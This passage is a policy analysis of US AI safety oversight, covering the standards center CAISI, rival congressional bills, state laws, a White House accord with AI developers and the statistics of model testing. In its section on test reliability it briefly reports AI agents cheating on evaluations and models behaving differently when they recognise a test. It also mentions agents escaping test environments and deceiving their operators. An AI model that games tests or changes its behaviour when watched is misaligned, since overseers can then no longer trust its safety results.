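The Trump administration renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025. The administration also made the center the industry's main contact in government for testing and joint research, according to SSTI, a nonprofit that follows science policy. In autumn 2026 the center became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, because "super intelligence" is Trump's preferred term for AI. A House bill would rename it the Center for AI Security and Innovation, restoring the initials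 CAISI.

The frequent renaming reflects CAISI's weak legal position. No statute establishes it, so each administration can redirect its work without asking Congress. Its budget also hasn't grown. Congress gave it up to $10 million for fiscal year 2026, about 1% of NIST's research funding. Its British counterpart gets about eight times as much, according to the Associated Press story *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (ABC News, 2026).

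CAISI has also lacked steady leadership. In April 2026 the administration hired a director and fired that person within days. The next director, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months, and NIST's director, Arvind Raman, took over as acting head (Bennet (2026), in *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*).

The White House has since taken more control. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report that three senior CAISI officials would answer to the president's science adviser and the national cyber director. A White House official attributed the move to poor coordination with the Commerce Department. Critics worry that the White House could change or suppress CAISI's findings to please the industry. Others think CAISI might get more attention and money if it were closer to the president.

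### What CAISI publishes and what it can test

In August 2026 members of Congress began asking why CAISI had stopped publishing its reports on the safety of particular models. CAISI still publishes guidance, so the halt seems to affect mainly those reports. By early December NIST was asking for comments on a CAISI draft about measuring how far AI helps people do harmful things, and CAISI had released advice on preparing for incidents during training and testing. Both documents use the "super intelligence" wording, so they must be recent. ABC News's report in November that CAISI had stopped publishing research altogether was therefore either too broad or soon out of date.

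CAISI can test open-weight models without the developer's cooperation because anyone can download and run them. It evaluated the Chinese open-weight model DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026. According to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, it also assessed GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026.

Leading American companies mostly keep their best models on their own servers, so CAISI needs the companies' permission to test the models before release. It has voluntary agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to test their models before and after release, according to CDO Magazine's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation Expands Partnerships With Frontier AI Developers* (2026). CAISI therefore has the least independent access to the models that American legislators are most likely to regulate.

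An executive order of 2 June 2026 set up voluntary federal reviews of new models, but the administration kept the review framework confidential. In Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), advocacy groups asked the president to publish it. Without the review procedure, outsiders can't tell how strict the reviews are or whether every company gets the same treatment. The government could publish the procedure and keep the test questions secret. Some secrecy is justified, because publishing questions about biological weapons could be dangerous and developers could train their models on the answers.

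CAISI may gain some practical influence through federal purchasing, because it has agreed to help the General Services Administration evaluate AI that agencies might buy. Purchasing rules also gave FIPS 140 much of its force. However, FIPS 140 sets requirements that a laboratory can check, and CAISI has no equivalent requirements for AI safety.

### What Congress might delegate

Several members of Congress want to give NIST or another agency a larger role. In June 2026 the House Science Committee unanimously approved a bill by Representative Jay Obernolte, a Republican, that would establish CAISI in law. The bill would authorise $20 million a year for fiscal years 2027 to 2032, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). An authorisation only permits spending, so Congress would still have to provide the money each year.

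Obernolte himself called $20 million "insufficient" for everything the bill asks CAISI to do. He proposed amendments to provide $100 million and remove a cap on how many technical experts CAISI could hire, but withdrew both because nobody yet knew the right numbers. The committee's chairman supported a higher figure but didn't want a dispute about money to delay the bill.

A broader bill that Obernolte drafted with Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, would require developers with annual revenue above $500 million to publish a framework explaining how they identify and manage catastrophic risks. Under the bill, a catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk of more than 50 deaths or injuries or more than $1 billion in property damage. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that violations could cost up to $1 million a day.

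The bill defines catastrophic risk but would let each developer choose its own thresholds for judging whether a model poses that risk. The first grid standards similarly let each power company decide which of its assets were critical. A developer with lenient thresholds could comply more easily than a cautious one. Outsiders could at least compare the published thresholds, which they could not do with the power companies' lists.

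Senator Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, would have NIST write the standards instead. Her October 2026 framework covers risks such as loss of control and AI agents that escape their test environments. Government and outside testers would examine models continuously, and independent auditors would check compliance. Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026) notes that the framework has no legislative text. It therefore sets no deadline for NIST, and a committee aide said that later negotiations would settle the penalties. Cantwell earlier co-sponsored a bill by Senator Todd Young, a Republican, that would have CAISI develop only voluntary testing standards.

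A bill from Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, would assign AI testing to the Energy Department, which runs the national nuclear laboratories. It would give the department 90 days to set up a programme and require developers of advanced systems to take part. The department might be able to set up the programme in that time, but developing reliable tests for loss of control would take much longer. Hawley said that the administration was already doing some of this informally and that he wanted "a little more process around it", according to Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026).

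| Proposal | Who would set the requirements | Would they bind developers? |
|---|---|---|
| Obernolte's CAISI bill | NIST, through CAISI | No |
| Young's bill | NIST, through CAISI | No |
| Obernolte and Trahan's bill | Congress in outline, each developer in detail | Yes |
| Cantwell's framework | NIST | Yes, but the penalties are undecided |
| Hawley and Blumenthal's bill | The Energy Department | Yes |

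Another bill, by Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, would leave less to a standards body. It would require a "kill switch" in powerful models and let the Department of Homeland Security order a shutdown. Someone would still have to specify what counts as a working kill switch, especially for a model with many copies running on different companies' servers.

In mid-September 2026, none of these proposals had enough support for a floor vote. House Speaker Mike Johnson said companies could regulate themselves, and Trump opposed new restrictions. Solender (2026) reported in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* that warnings from AI companies' employees had revived interest in the existing bills, but most legislation needs 60 votes in the Senate. Obernolte's CAISI bill, which had gone furthest, was one of the least demanding for developers.

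### State laws that rely on recognised frameworks

States have moved faster than Congress, partly by referring to existing documents from NIST and others. Texas's AI law, which took effect in January 2026, forbids certain uses of AI, such as deliberately encouraging people to harm themselves. A company that finds its own violation through an internal review has a defence if it substantially complies with NIST's generative AI profile or another recognised framework.

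The Texas law refers to the most recent version of the profile, so the reference won't become outdated, as the reference to a 1969 edition in OSHA's forklift rule did. But this also gives a federal agency influence over a state legal defence. If NIST weakened the profile, the defence could become easier for companies to use without any action by Texas legislators.

Colorado's 2024 law on high-risk AI, as first passed, relied more heavily on such frameworks. Companies that used AI for decisions about jobs, housing or loans would have had to run a risk management programme. The law named NIST's framework and the international standard ISO/IEC 42001 as benchmarks for judging whether the programme was reasonable. A company that found and fixed a violation could also cite its compliance with either one in its defence. In 2025 legislators postponed the law's effective date from February to June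 2026.

Both states face the problem that Ohio's safe harbour has with the Cybersecurity Framework. A judge in Texas would have to decide whether a company substantially complied with a list of more than 200 suggestions, many of which don't apply to its product.

Since January 2026, California's law on frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems, has required large developers to publish a safety framework and explain how they take account of national standards, international standards and industry best practice. The state can fine a developer for breaking its own published commitments. Following NIST's framework is not a defence under the law. Developers don't have to adopt any particular standard, so California didn't have to wait for one to be written.

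For three years, Obernolte and Trahan's bill would override state rules on how companies develop AI, although states could still regulate its use. According to a document from Trahan's office, the bill would turn frontier safety laws in California, New York and Illinois into federal standards, which state attorneys general could still enforce. Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation objected that it would turn the current minimum into a maximum. His objection is strongest if the science of testing improves during those three years, because states could not respond with stricter requirements for development.

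### The White House Accord

While Congress debated, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed an accord with the White House on 29 September 2026. It covers monitoring of their models, internal controls, outside assessment and review by a board committee. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that Trump called the accord "morally binding", but that nobody announced a way to enforce it.

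The Accord had no dates until 3 December, when the companies and the administration's AI task force agreed on several. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists them:

| Due by the end of | What each company promised |
|---|---|
| December 2026 | A team of its own staff to watch over the safety of its models |
| December 2026 | A contract with an outside auditor |
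| December 2026 | A public timetable for technical safety controls |
| January 2027 | Minimum internal standards for those controls |
| January 2027 | A board committee meeting on compliance (an aim, not a firm promise) |

The third commitment covers controls to "ensure models do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways", according to *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters story in The Jerusalem Post. The signatories promised to have the minimum standards in place, but the commitment does not name anyone outside the companies to write them. Each of the six companies will therefore probably write its own, and these could all differ.

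If they meet the deadline, the companies will have standards four months after signing the Accord, far faster than NIST wrote its framework. They can move this fast because they don't need a consensus among competitors, a public comment period or anyone's approval. They will also probably finish before the task force. The task force began 120 days of work in mid-October, which end around mid-February 2027, and asked the president's science advisers for a report on the risks of AI (Gold (2026), in *White House’s AI task force gets to work*).

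The external auditors might make up for some of this, but Desai (2026) points out in *Schellman CEO* that the Accord does not specify who qualifies as an auditor or what independence means. A company could hire the firm that designed its controls, or limit the audit to the controls it expects to pass. Desai's company sells AI audits and could benefit from stricter rules on auditors, but the Accord does leave this gap. FIPS 140 requires an accredited laboratory and a government review of its report, whereas the Accord requires neither and sets no deadline for the audit.

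Desai also recommends that auditors disclose their commercial ties, explain their methods and state what they left out. The companies could accept these conditions without waiting for better tests of the models. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, described the Accord as a start. The choice of auditors will give some early evidence of how serious the companies are.

### How often new models appear

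Any standard for AI has to cope with frequent new releases. These were the main ones from three leading developers in 2025:

| Developer | Releases | Average gap |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4.5 (February), o3 (April), GPT-5 (August), GPT-5.1 (November), GPT-5.2 (December) | About 10 weeks |
| Anthropic | Claude 3.7 Sonnet (February), Claude 4 (May), Opus 4.1 (August), Sonnet 4.5 (September), Opus 4.5 (November) | About 10 weeks |
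| Google | Gemini 2.5 Pro (March), Gemini 3 Pro (November) | About 8 months |

The averages depend on which releases count as major, and some of these models were modest updates. The pace was similar in early 2026. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 in February, about ten weeks after Opus 4.5, and OpenAI released GPT-5.4 in March, twelve weeks after GPT-5.2.

NIST can't write a new document for every model. In early December 2026, the public still had 11 weeks to comment on CAISI's draft about harmful uses, which is longer than the typical gap between OpenAI's or Anthropic's model releases in 2025. But a good test method can outlast the models it applies to, as the method for checking AES products has.

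Certification would be a bigger problem. If each AI certificate covered one version and took six months or more, as FIPS 140 certificates can, a developer might replace a model once or twice before its certificate arrived. Regulators could avoid this by certifying the developer's testing process instead, but then they would know less about each model.

### Whether a test could support a pass mark

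Setting a pass mark requires a test that gives consistent results and predicts how a model will behave in use. Nobody has such a test yet for many of the most serious risks.

The first difficulty is that when failures are rare, the test result depends heavily on chance. The imaginary dosing tool gave 2 dangerous answers in 1,000 tests, so the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.2 to 7 per 1,000. The company that tolerates 5 per 1,000 therefore can't be confident that its tool meets its own limit.

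Showing that a failure is rare takes many more tests. If a model passes *n* independent tests without a failure, an evaluator can be 95% confident that the true failure rate is below roughly 3/*n*. To show with the same confidence that a model fails less than once in 100,000 uses, the evaluator would need about 300,000 tests without a failure. This bound holds only if the tests resemble real use, and a hostile user will look for questions that the evaluator didn't ask.

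NIST has begun to address the statistics of AI evaluation. Its report AI 800-3 argues that evaluators should explicitly choose a statistical model for analysing their results. For example, a score on 500 coding problems may describe an AI system's performance on only those problems, or estimate its performance on similar ones. The estimate for similar problems is more uncertain, but it is usually what matters to a regulator.

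Better statistics won't help if the model finds a way around the test. CAISI has written about AI agents that cheat on evaluations. For example, an agent asked to repair a program might find the published repair online, and its high score would then be weak evidence of its programming ability. Models may also behave differently when they can recognise a test, which makes a good result on a safety test less reassuring about how they will act after release. Anthropic's testers reported in September 2025 that Claude Sonnet 4.5 sometimes wrote that it thought it was being tested.

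Another problem with tests of harmful uses is that the risk depends on the user as well as the model. CAISI's draft deals with uplift, the extra ability that AI gives a person. Suppose 50 novices attempt a laboratory task with ordinary internet access and 10 succeed, while 15 of another 50 succeed with a model's help. The model seems to raise the success rate by 10 percentage points. But the 95% confidence interval runs from a drop of about 7 points to a rise of about 27, so the experiment can't show whether the model helped. A larger trial would narrow the range, but it would cost more and take longer, and the developer might release a new model before it ended.

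Binding standards are still possible despite these problems, because an auditor can already check many things besides a model's behaviour. A standard could require developers to protect their model files with specified security controls, report serious incidents within a fixed number of days, or keep records of what their agents do during tests. It could also require them to report the number of tests and the confidence interval with every safety score. A pass mark for loss of control or deception is much harder to justify, and setting one too early might reward developers for training their models to pass the test.

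### The case for and against NIST

NIST's best qualification is its experience with measurement, since the main technical obstacle to AI safety standards is the lack of reliable tests. It also has a good reputation among many researchers because of the AES competition, and companies may share more information with an agency that can't fine them. OpenAI has asked policymakers to give CAISI more funding and support, which suggests that at least one major developer is comfortable working with it, but companies also have reasons to prefer a tester without enforcement powers.

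Congress could supply the missing powers without turning NIST into a regulator. NIST could write the standards and another agency could enforce them, much as FERC can enforce grid standards that NERC writes. Cantwell's framework would allow this. Her committee's aide also suggested that national security experts test whether a model can design biological or nuclear weapons, and that outside testers examine whether agents deceive their operators.

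The Energy Department is a plausible alternative for weapons risks, since its laboratories already work with classified information, while CAISI leads only unclassified evaluations. Trahan argues that the responsibility belongs in the Commerce Department, "out in the open", rather than within the national security agencies. NIST's experience with the NSA supports her concern about secrecy, but CAISI's confidential reviews and missing reports show that putting the work in the Commerce Department doesn't guarantee openness.

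CAISI's small budget is the easiest of its weaknesses to fix. The $100 million a year that Obernolte proposed and then withdrew would be ten times its current budget but only about 12% of NIST's research funding in 2026. Americans for Responsible Innovation, which welcomed CAISI's creation in 2025, said Congress needed to give it "sufficient resources and authority". More staff would help CAISI test more models, but it would still need each company's permission unless Congress made access compulsory.

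CAISI's duties may also conflict. It is supposed to evaluate companies' models critically while serving as the industry's main contact in government. NIST also lists guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies" by foreign governments among CAISI's tasks, which could make it awkward for the office to publish results that support stricter rules abroad.

A law that established CAISI, set its duties and required it to publish its findings would make political interference harder. It would not prevent interference, and neither would moving the work from the Commerce Department to the Energy Department, because the president can dismiss either secretary at will. Congress tried to protect the Election Assistance Commission with a bipartisan board, but the president removed the remaining commissioners.
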